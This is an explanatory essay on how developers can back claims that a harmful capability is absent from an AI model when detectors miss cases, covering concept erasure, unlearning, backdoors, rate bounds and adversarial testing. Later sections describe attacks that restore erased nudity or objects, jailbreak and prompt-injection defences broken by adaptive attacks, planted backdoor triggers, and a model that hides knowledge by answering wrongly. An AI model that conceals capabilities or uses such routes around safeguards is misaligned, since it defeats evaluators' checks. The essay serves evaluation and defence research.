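# Proving that something is absent from an AI system when the detector makes mistakes

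## What a claim of absence says and where the detector enters

An absence claim says that an AI model or its training data does not contain or produce a specified harmful thing. Developers make such claims about image generators that should no longer draw naked people, language models that should no longer explain how to make a weapon, and networks that should contain no hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. Nobody can check every output by hand, so the evidence usually comes from a *detector*, an automated procedure that labels an output, a data item or a whole model as having the harmful property or not. Detectors sometimes miss harmful cases, and each missed case is counted as a success, so a detector that misses more of them can make a model look safer.

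A test in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. It compared Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, with nine versions of it, each edited by a different method to stop it from drawing nudity. On standard prompts for nudity, the detector (a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together) flagged 35.6% of the unedited generator's images and 0.0% of those from the version edited with SalUn, one of these methods. It also flagged 0.0% of the SalUn version's images under each of six attacks that search for unusual prompts, or strings of numbers that stand in for prompts, to bring the nudity back. Many developers would stop testing there, but under a seventh attack, TINA+, which uses no text, the detector flagged 47.5% of the SalUn version's images, compared with 42.4% of the unedited generator's.

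The seven zeros showed that prompts which used to produce nudity no longer did, even when software had optimised them for the purpose, but they did not show that no route to nudity remained. SalUn also made the pictures worse in general, which could partly explain the zeros, since a generator that produced only grey smears would pass any nudity test. On FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real photographs, its version scored 31.1 and the original scored 14.0. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a low flag rate alone does not establish that the picture still shows the scene in the prompt.

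### Rarity, unreachability and removal

Saying that a harmful output is "absent" from a model can mean at least three things. *Rarity* means that the output appears less often than a stated rate on a stated set of inputs. *Unreachability* means that no input produces it. *Removal* means that the model holds nothing from which anyone could recover it, even by further training. Removal implies unreachability (setting aside inputs that themselves contain the harmful content), and unreachability implies rarity on every set of inputs, but the reverse implications do not hold.

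A rarity claim is only as good as its description of the inputs, and that description is easy to get wrong. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps while the prompt steers it, so the prompt is only part of the input. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran 200 nudity prompts through several edited models, once with the benchmark's fixed random seed, which determines the starting noise, and then with twenty random seeds. For an editing method named ESD, about 28 of the 200 images failed at the fixed seed. The researchers then kept only the prompts that had passed and changed nothing but the seed. Nudity came back in 7% of the images, and for another method, UCE, in 25%. (The paper's most striking figure, 55%, belongs to a method that had failed on 152 of the 200 prompts to begin with, so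 it had never erased much.)

The fixed-seed test gave a roughly accurate overall rate for ESD, 14% compared with 12.75% over 4,000 images with varied seeds, but it was unreliable for judging whether individual prompts were safe. A developer could have correctly claimed a rate "under 15% on prompts like these", but would have been wrong to claim that the 172 passing prompts were safe.

A concept can be rare in a model's outputs and still be reachable. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten kinds of object and three art styles, one at a time. After an edit with UCE, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of images from plain prompts. The researchers then used textual inversion, which adjusts the numbers standing for a word until the model produces the wanted concept. The figure rose to 71.2%, though 4.4% remains correct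 for plain prompts.

Removal is a stricter claim still. *TRACE* (2025) defines complete erasure as leaving the model with no distinguishable representation of the concept anywhere in its generation process. Lu and colleagues distinguish edits that steer generation away from a concept the model could still draw from edits that suppress the ability to draw it. Prompts may not show which kind of edit was made, but further training sometimes does. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took models from which various methods had erased a concept and fine-tuned them (trained them briefly on new material) on four photographs of a dog. With the Co-Erasing method, the share of prompts that yielded a gun rose from 0.00 to 0.14 after this training. For nudity, the share rose from 0.02 to 0.30 on ordinary prompts and from 0.12 to 0.77 on prompts that an attack had optimised. Four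 pictures of a dog are unlikely to have taught a model to draw naked people, so the ability probably survived the erasure, though other kinds of recovery are harder to interpret.

Which claim a developer needs depends on who will hold the model. A company that runs a generator on its own servers and controls its inputs and outputs may need only rarity. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it needs something close to removal, since any user can then do what Li and colleagues did.

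### Unsafe images, hazardous knowledge and backdoors

Absence claims come up in many places, but three cases cover most of the difficulties.

The plainest evidence comes from unsafe images. *Concept erasure* means changing an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content but keeps its other abilities. The obvious alternative is to retrain the model from scratch on cleaned data, which is expensive and can damage the model in unpredictable ways, according to *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Erasure methods are cheaper. ESD fine-tunes the model so that a prompt for the concept produces something else. UCE directly computes new values for some of the weights that connect text to image. The ActErase method leaves the weights alone and replaces some of the model's internal signals while it generates. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector named NudeNet counted 665 exposed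 body parts in the original model's images and 6 in the images made with ActErase.

NudeNet detects body parts, and researchers choose which ones count as nudity. Li and colleagues count an image as a failure if NudeNet finds, among other things, bare feet, armpits or a belly. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), which describes NudeNet as the standard evaluator in this literature, counts only the anus, genitals and female breasts. The two papers also set different confidence thresholds. "No nudity" is therefore a different claim in each paper, even if the detector makes no errors. The choice of detector determines what counts as harmful content as well as how often it is found.

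For language models, the corresponding worry is *hazardous knowledge*, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a particular kind of system. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses such knowledge. Some researchers on image models, including Komaei Koma and colleagues, also use the word for concept erasure. One common approach continues the model's training with an objective that penalises good answers on the dangerous subject and rewards unchanged behaviour on everything else. Developers can then test the model with an exam on the subject and count a score no better than guessing as success. Or they can ask open questions and pass the answers to a *judge*, a language model or trained classifier that acts as a detector of harmful text. However, a model can hold knowledge without using it. If it has learned to give wrong answers on virology,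 it can score as poorly on the exam as a model that no longer has the knowledge.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the secret input feature that sets it off, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the desired misbehaviour. The model is designed to behave normally without the trigger, so ordinary test inputs give much the same results for a clean network and for one with a backdoor. A rarity claim about ordinary inputs can therefore be true and still be little evidence that the network has no backdoor. Backdoor detectors often label whole models or items of training data, whereas a nudity detector labels single outputs.

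### The arithmetic of misses

Suppose a model produces 10,000 images, of which 100 are unsafe, and a detector goes through them all with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe images | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.6. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,900 out of 9,900, or 1. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 60 out of 60, or 1. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful case that the detector does not flag, and here there are 40. Precision is the easiest of these to check because a person only has to review the flagged cases, but that review cannot reveal any of the 40 misses.

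The *true rate* is the share of cases that are in fact harmful, and the *apparent rate* is the share that the detector flags. One identity connects them:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first product is the share of all cases that are harmful and caught by the detector, and the second is the share that are false alarms. With the table's figures, the sum is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99 = 0.006, or 60 images in 10,000. Reporting 0.6% would understate the true rate of 1% by two fifths.

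Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this identity to language-model judges and trace the resulting correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They also show that an imperfect detector tends to overstate low rates, because false alarms outnumber missed cases, and to understate high ones. If the specificity in the example is 0.99, the detector flags 159 images, 99 of them safe, so the apparent rate is too high, at 1.59%. With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel out when about 2.4% of the images are unsafe, so the total looks right even though the detector still misses two in five unsafe images.

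Veterinary scientists, who have to certify herds and countries as free from disease, usually set specificity to 1. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of the methods behind such certificates, explain that when an infection is rare or absent, somebody investigates every positive result until it proves true or false, so false alarms drop out of the final count. The same holds for an image test only if a person checks each flagged picture. Negative results get no such follow-up, so the misses remain. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports that a nudity detector missed 11.94% even on generated images chosen to be easy.

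When specificity is 1, the identity rearranges to true rate = apparent rate ÷ sensitivity. This gives the 1% in the example (0.006 ÷ 0.6), provided the sensitivity figure is correct for these images. If the detector flagged no images, the formula doesn't help, because it gives a true rate of zero whether sensitivity is 0.6 or 0.06. If sensitivity is 0, the apparent rate is zero whatever the model produces. A developer whose detector flagged nothing therefore needs to calculate an *upper bound*, the highest true rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence.

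### One failure against a clean sheet

One confirmed unsafe image refutes the claim that unsafe images are unreachable, meaning that no input produces one, and no number of later clean results can restore it. A clean result supports the claim only to the extent that the test would have caught a failure. If a batch contains a single unsafe image and the detector's sensitivity is 0.6, the detector misses the image and the batch looks clean four times in ten. The batch may also leave out the inputs that produce unsafe images. For livestock, Meletis and colleagues say that absolute proof of freedom from infection would take a perfect test on every animal, which they regard as impossible. Testers could at least get through every animal in a herd, but there are far too many combinations of prompt and starting noise for anyone to try them all.

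Claims that a behaviour is rare differ from claims that it is absent because they allow for some failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, by Kaur's formulas a test of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single harmful output still favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, since about five would be expected at 1%. A test with no failures can therefore be strong evidence about common harms. At rates a hundred times lower, the same result barely changes the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them in favour of the higher rate.

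These rates depend on the test's scoring rule, so they omit any harm that the detector never flags. Kaur proposes adding a *positive control*, which means running the same procedure on a model that certainly has the capability and recording how often the procedure finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the resulting detection rate. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell whether a test found nothing because the capability is absent or because the test cannot detect it.

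There are four competing views of what could justify an absence claim in these conditions. On the statistical view, a developer can justify claiming only that a failure is rare, by testing a large sample of stated inputs, allowing for the detector's misses, and reporting an upper bound on the failure rate. On the adversarial view, clean results count for little until a capable attacker who knows the defence has searched for a failure and found none. On the internal view, behaviour can never establish what a model still contains, so investigators have to examine its weights and internal signals. On the construction view, absence has to come from how developers built the model, above all from keeping the harmful material out of its training data, though the filters that Sun and colleagues mention for this include the detector NudeNet.

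## The view that absence means a rate below a stated limit

Developers who take the statistical view claim only an upper bound on the rate at which a model produces nudity, not that it never does. One advantage of this weaker claim is that testers need only the model's outputs, not a theory of how it works. They can also calculate in advance how many outputs they need to test. A failure weakens the claim without refuting it. If all of 520 tested outputs are harmless, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.6%, and if one is harmful, the bound rises to about 0.9%.

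Many decisions also depend on the rate of failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of an aircraft warning system that sounds too late under some combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. Finding the combination proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions. Neither a counterexample nor a failed search for one gives that rate.

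Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet caused a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to compute an upper limit on the true complication rate whenever they read of a rate of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

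### What a clean sample rules out

Assume for now that the detector makes no mistakes and that the test inputs are independent random draws. If the true rate is p, one output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean result would be. By the usual convention, testers reject every value of p at which the luck would be rarer than one in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

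upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 30 outputs it gives 10%, compared with an exact figure of 9.5%, and the difference shrinks for larger samples.

The 95% means that if the rate were at or above the bound, a test of this length would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

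Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces nothing harmful on all 520, the upper bound on its rate of harm is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that produces harm once in a thousand requests passes the test 59.4% of the time. To cut that chance to 5%, testers would need 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined. Each tenfold reduction in the rate multiplies the number of prompts by ten, so a rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

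The method therefore fails for the rarest and worst harms. For these, Kaur advises looking for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks, which concedes something to the rival views. But a developer can at least predict the failure before starting, since 520 prompts are clearly too few to exclude a rate of one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that each prompt is a fresh trial, and benchmark prompts seldom are. Their writers often start from a few templates and paraphrase them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth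 about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the families directly.)

Image tests have the same problem when they reuse prompts, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did to get 4,000 images from 200 prompts. If the random seed made no difference, those images would carry no more information than 200. The seed did make a difference, so the effective sample size is between 200 and 4,000, and a tester has to estimate it from the results.

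A report can also leave it unclear what its authors counted. Kaur discusses the published documentation for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a number of prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

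### When the detector misses

Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, an output leads to a confirmed flag with probability sensitivity × p, so the probability of a clean result becomes

(1 − sensitivity × p)^n

A test that finds nothing bounds only the product of the rate and the detector's sensitivity. To bound the rate itself, testers have to divide that bound by the sensitivity. Compared with a perfect detector, a sensitivity of 0.5 doubles the bound for a given sample size, or doubles the sample needed to reach a given bound.

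| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 1,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed to exclude a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 299 |
| 0.6 | 0.50% | 498 |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 598 |
| 0.05 | 6.0% | 5,990 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

Most of this table favors the statistical view. Even a detector that misses 19 out of 20 harmful images can exclude a 1% rate if the developer generates 5,990 images, which is not many for an image generator. A developer who knows how poor the detector's sensitivity is can make up for it by paying for more testing.

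A developer who knows only that the detector's sensitivity lies between 0.05 and 0.6 has to report a bound of 6% after 1,000 clean outputs, because the true sensitivity might be 0.05. At a sensitivity of about 0.003, the bound reaches 100%, because even if every output were harmful, the detector would miss all 1,000 one time in twenty. If the sensitivity may be zero, there is no bound at any sample size. Testers can estimate sensitivity by running the detector on images they know to be harmful, but the estimate applies only if those images resemble the harmful ones this model would produce.

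*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of clinical studies, similarly tells researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they apply the rule of three to a report of zero cases. If the researchers running a trial never ask patients about headaches, they will report no headaches, however many patients they enroll.

### How veterinary scientists certify freedom from disease

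Veterinary scientists have worked for about four decades on how to certify that a population is free from disease using imperfect tests on a sample of animals. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) summarises the three quantities they use. *Design prevalence* is the level of infection, as a hypothetical share of the population, that the programme should be able to detect. *Surveillance sensitivity* is the probability that the whole programme would find at least one positive animal if infection were present at the design prevalence. The *probability of freedom* is the probability that the population is uninfected, given that the programme found nothing.

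Meletis and colleagues describe the procedure as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the infection is present at or above the design prevalence, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims freedom from infection. They say the programme must decide beforehand what counts as a case, which population and period the claim covers, and what design prevalence to use.

Take a design prevalence of 1%, a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a sample of 300 animals from a large population, all of which test negative. The surveillance sensitivity is

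1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)^300 = 0.91

This is the formula for the imperfect detector again, with animals in place of outputs. It means that if 1% of animals were infected, the programme would have had a 91% chance of finding one. To get from there to a probability of freedom, the scientists need a *prior*, the probability they would have given to freedom before testing. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives

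0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.92

The probability of freedom depends heavily on the prior and the design prevalence, neither of which can be determined from the test results. The same 300 negative tests give a probability of freedom of only 0.55 with a prior of 0.1, but 0.99 with a prior of 0.9. With the prior back at 0.5 and a design prevalence of 0.1%, surveillance sensitivity drops to 0.21 and the probability of freedom to 0.56, barely above the prior.

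Because infections spread, scientists can choose a design prevalence that an infectious disease would at least reach if it were present. Excluding that level therefore comes close to excluding the disease. Harmful outputs do not spread, and a model that produces nudity once in ten million images may go on doing so indefinitely. When a developer borrows this method, "free" can therefore only mean that the rate is below the one the developer chose to look for.

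Treating detection as a chain of steps does carry over. Cameron and colleagues list the steps by which a farmer's report reveals foot and mouth disease: the animals show signs, the farmer notices, the farmer calls a vet, the vet suspects the disease and takes samples, the laboratory tests them, and the test comes back positive. The sensitivity of the system is the product of these six probabilities. If each were 0.9, the system would catch only 53% of cases. The same calculation applies to an image test. If a detector flags 60% of harmful images and a human reviewer wrongly dismisses one in ten of the correct flags, the sensitivity is 0.54, and a developer who enters 0.6 in the formula reports too low a bound.

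Polio in Nigeria let scientists check the method against a known outcome. Surveillance teams found no wild type 1 poliovirus there from August 2014 to June 2016, and the authorities came close to declaring it eliminated. In July 2016 the virus turned up again in the north-eastern state of Borno. Its genes linked it weakly to a virus last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been circulating undetected all along.

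Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated how strongly those 23 months without a detection supported the conclusion that the virus was absent. Nigeria looked for the virus by testing stool from children with sudden paralysis and by sampling sewage. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, and the sewage sites covered on average about 3% of a district's population. The researchers set the design prevalence at one infection per 100,000 children in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. They estimate that the two methods together had a 5–9% chance of detecting infection at that level in any one month. Starting from a prior of 0.5, they calculated an 85% probability of freedom after the 23 months, with an uncertainty interval of 77% to 90%.

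A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. If each month has a 7% chance of detecting the virus when it is present, the chance of missing it for 23 months in a row is 0.93^23, or 0.19. With a prior of 0.5, that gives a probability of freedom of 84%. Almost two years without a detection is therefore about as strong evidence of absence as one negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.8.

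If the authorities had required 95%, they would not have considered a declaration in 2016. When they certified elimination in August 2020, the model's figure was 98% and no wild virus had appeared since 2016. An earlier modelling study, which used data up to March 2015, made much stronger assumptions about surveillance. It concluded that if the virus was still present, there was a more than 99% chance that a case would be detected by the end of 2015. The next case was not detected until July 2016.

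This is encouraging for the method, but two episodes are too few to show that its probabilities are accurate in general, and the researchers knew both outcomes when they judged their assumptions to be reasonable. The results depended heavily on one of those assumptions, the design prevalence. When it was set at one in 10,000, the model gave a high probability of freedom from the virus by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading.

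The routine measures of surveillance quality had also looked excellent. Most districts reported cases of paralysis at at least ten times the target rate. But conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible, and the virus persisted there. Health officials could learn little from a national average about the places where infection was most likely to survive. A detector of harmful images can have the same weakness if it performs well overall but badly on the one kind of image that a model still produces.

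### How much prior belief a bound needs

The prior of 0.5 in the livestock example was arbitrary. When a test produces many failures, the data usually outweigh a badly chosen prior, but they may not when it produces none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that an assessor who writes down a complete prior distribution because the calculation requires one adds unjustified assumptions, which can then decide the result.

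Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers developed for software in nuclear plants and later applied to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than this target". Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that belief. The assessor then finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that level of confidence.

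For a test without failures, the worst prior is simple. Call the target rate ε, the confidence in it θ and the limit that the developer wants to claim p, where p is higher than ε. The worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. It places the rest at p, or a hair above it, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. After n clean results, the confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

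θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues use this to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

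The same formula works for an image generator. With a target of 0.01%, a claim of "below 1%" and a perfect detector, a developer who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs 76 clean images, one with 50% needs 296 and one with 10% needs 517. The formula may be most useful in reverse, to find how high a prior probability the target needs for a given number of clean images to support the claim. After 200 clean images, the claim holds at 95% confidence for anyone whose prior was at least 72%. After 500, a prior of 12% is enough. Readers can then decide whether their own prior was that high, and the developer doesn't have to persuade them of a whole distribution.

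Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety components, such as one that brings a car to a stop. For an image model, it would have to come from something like evidence about the training data, so part of the argument would rest on how developers built the model and not on the test. If the method starts with only this belief, no amount of testing can support a bound tighter than ε.

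This caution greatly increases the number of clean runs needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many clean runs it takes to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, it takes 4,602. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst about everything else. The number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

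Some statisticians think the caution is misplaced. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says "It is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends putting all the available information into the prior and reporting the full distribution that results. According to the paper, upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, if two models both pass their tests, one on 200 images and the other on 2,000, their bounds are 1.5% and 0.15%. The tenfold difference reflects how much the developers tested and may have nothing to do with the models. Reporting the full distribution from an informative prior seems right for a developer choosing between the two. A public claim of absence is different because outsiders have little reason to share the developer's prior. A bound that holds for every prior meeting one modest condition gives them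 less to take on trust.

Conservative methods also explain why a result can seem too good. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that the test runs are independent. Confidence in the software then rises with the first clean runs, peaks and eventually falls, because a longer clean record increases the suspicion that something other than reliability explains it. They suggest that the test cases may be too easy, or that the procedure that checks each result may miss some failures. If the assessor also thinks the software may have no faults, confidence levels off short of certainty instead of falling.

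A detector that may be blind to a model's failures limits confidence in the same way. Suppose that before testing, a developer gives a 50% probability to the model producing no nudity, 45% to its producing some that the detector can see, and 5% to its producing some that the detector cannot see. Clean results gradually rule out the second possibility, but they can't distinguish the first from the third because the detector reports nothing in either case. The developer's confidence that the model is clean can therefore approach 50 ÷ 55, or about 91%, but it will stay below that however many images are tested.

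A standard conservative analysis does not include this possibility unless the analyst adds it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even cautious assessments can be dangerously optimistic when records note that a failure happened but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. The paper's method is conservative about the prior and the detail of the records, but it does not account for detector mistakes. It assumes that somebody has correctly established which decisions were failures, and Salako and Muhammad say they do not model errors in those labels.

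### From test inputs to deployment inputs

The main objection to the statistical view applies even when the detector is perfect. A bound holds only for the distribution of inputs that the testers sampled from, and users may send different ones. In Kaur's version of the argument, all of a model's failures lie in a region of inputs that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of real use. Testers will then almost always see no failures, even though the model fails nearly every time in deployment. Without an assumption that links the test inputs to those in real use, zero failures in a test puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

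A small program in Ray and Thakkar's paper is another example. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. They assume a distribution in which small numbers are far more common than large ones. About one input in 176 is then 50 or more, so the failure rate cannot exceed 0.6%. If users instead sent whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal frequency, half of the inputs would be 50 or more, and the same program's failure rate could be as high as 50%.

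Kaur also compared real test suites with real use. By one measure of similarity in wording, prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, score 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against 9,089 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The gap is unsurprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, and a set of harmful requests should be harder than ordinary traffic. A comparison with requests from people who do want something harmful would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

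The obvious remedy is to test on the inputs the system will receive. Salako and Zhao's method requires each test case to come up in testing with the same probability as in operation. A company that runs a chatbot can get fairly close by sampling from its own logs, at least until its users change. But one that publishes a model's weights has no logs to sample, and strangers will choose the inputs.

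When testers cannot sample from deployment, they can assume a relationship between the test and deployment distributions and compute what follows from it. The simplest such assumption limits how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in testing, so an upper bound of 0.3% in testing becomes 3% in deployment.

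Another kind of claim is only that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on that basis the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. With that confidence, a thousand winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones.

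The discount is steep because even slight doubt about the link greatly increases the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles in the second city, and at 80% it needs 170 million. They explain that the last figure exceeds what the first city required because the strong initial belief in the car's safety applied only to the first city. Past a certain point, more miles without a death in the first city make the second look worse, because a near-perfect record fits well with the hypothesis that the first city was easy. A model that never fails on a benchmark would likewise fit the hypothesis that the benchmark was easy.

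These assumptions are reasonable for a car driving in a new season or city, but not for an AI model that some users deliberately try to make fail. Once those users find an input that works, they can send it repeatedly and share it, so an input that would come up once in a billion random draws can make up everything they send. No fixed ratio between test and deployment frequencies holds in that case, and a bound from random sampling does not apply to how often such users succeed.

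## The view that only a failed search by a capable attacker counts

When users choose their own inputs, an average over a fixed set of test inputs is the wrong measure. Someone who wants a nude picture from an image generator tries different prompts, builds on those that partly work, and stops at the first success. On the adversarial view, a developer needs to know how hard it is to find an input that makes the system fail, and can learn this only by having a capable attacker search for one.

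Computer security has long worked this way. Cryptographers call a system secure if no attacker within a stated limit of computing power can break it. They also assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, because a defence that depends on keeping its design secret fails once the design is known. An *adaptive attack* is a search for failures that uses this knowledge of the particular defence. By this standard, a test that replays old attacks shows little more than that the developer prepared for them.

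### From image classifiers to chatbots

Researchers who defended image classifiers were slow to learn that a failed attack counts only if the attacker is capable. They were trying to stop *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Attack programs find these alterations by following the gradient, which measures how each small change to the image would affect the classifier's answer. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied mainly on making the gradient useless to attackers. Adversarial examples still existed, and modified attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Designers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences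 whose designers had already done this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers working on language models then forgot the lesson. They tested 12 published defences, some against *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, and some against *prompt injections*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported a near-zero *attack success rate*, the share of attempts scored as having produced the harmful output. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it and gave it ample computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one, MetaSecAlign, the success rate was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with theirs.

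The attacks used no fundamentally new idea. Each one repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the responses, kept the best inputs and tried variations on them. Results against one defence, MELON, give a rough measure of how much it helps to know a defence's design. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so persistence alone accounted for most of the success.

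Human attackers did better still. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every case on a selected subset of defences and tasks, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Against image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs had beaten any human attacker. A developer who tests a chatbot only with automated attacks, which are cheaper, may therefore miss failures that people would find.

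This history should lower confidence in a new defence that only its designers have attacked. It probably overstates the problem a little, because a broken defence makes a better paper than an unbroken one. Nasr and colleagues also accept that no experiment can show a defence to be robust, and write that a test can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

### Erased concepts that came back

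Concept erasure is a good test of the adversarial view because researchers know what the model could draw before the edit. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods, all those they knew of for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. Their attacker knows the erasure method and has the model's weights, some example pictures and moderate computing power. The attacker may not change the weights, so a successful attack can't be explained by retraining that taught the model the concept again. The search used a form of textual inversion, applied to an invented word.

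| | Original model | Edited models, plain prompts | Edited models, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object, share recognised (four methods) | 77.9% | 13.7% | 68.8% |
| Two celebrities, share recognised (four methods) | 90.9% | 12.5% | 67.1% |
| Exposed body parts, average count (seven methods) | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.9 |

The body count after the search is higher than for the original model because the researchers added the invented word to every test prompt, including many that do not ask for nudity. For artistic styles, they used 50 human raters instead of a detector. The average rating for resemblance to the artist rose from 1.31 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, so the search did more than fool a classifier.

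Two of the seven methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the picture away from the concept while the model generates it. Standard textual inversion failed to recover the concept from either. The researchers then rewrote the search to account for the steering, and the share of recognisable objects rose from 28.6% to 76.2% for one method and from 23.0% to 79.5% for the other. A tester who had only the standard tool would have wrongly reported that both methods had erased the concept.

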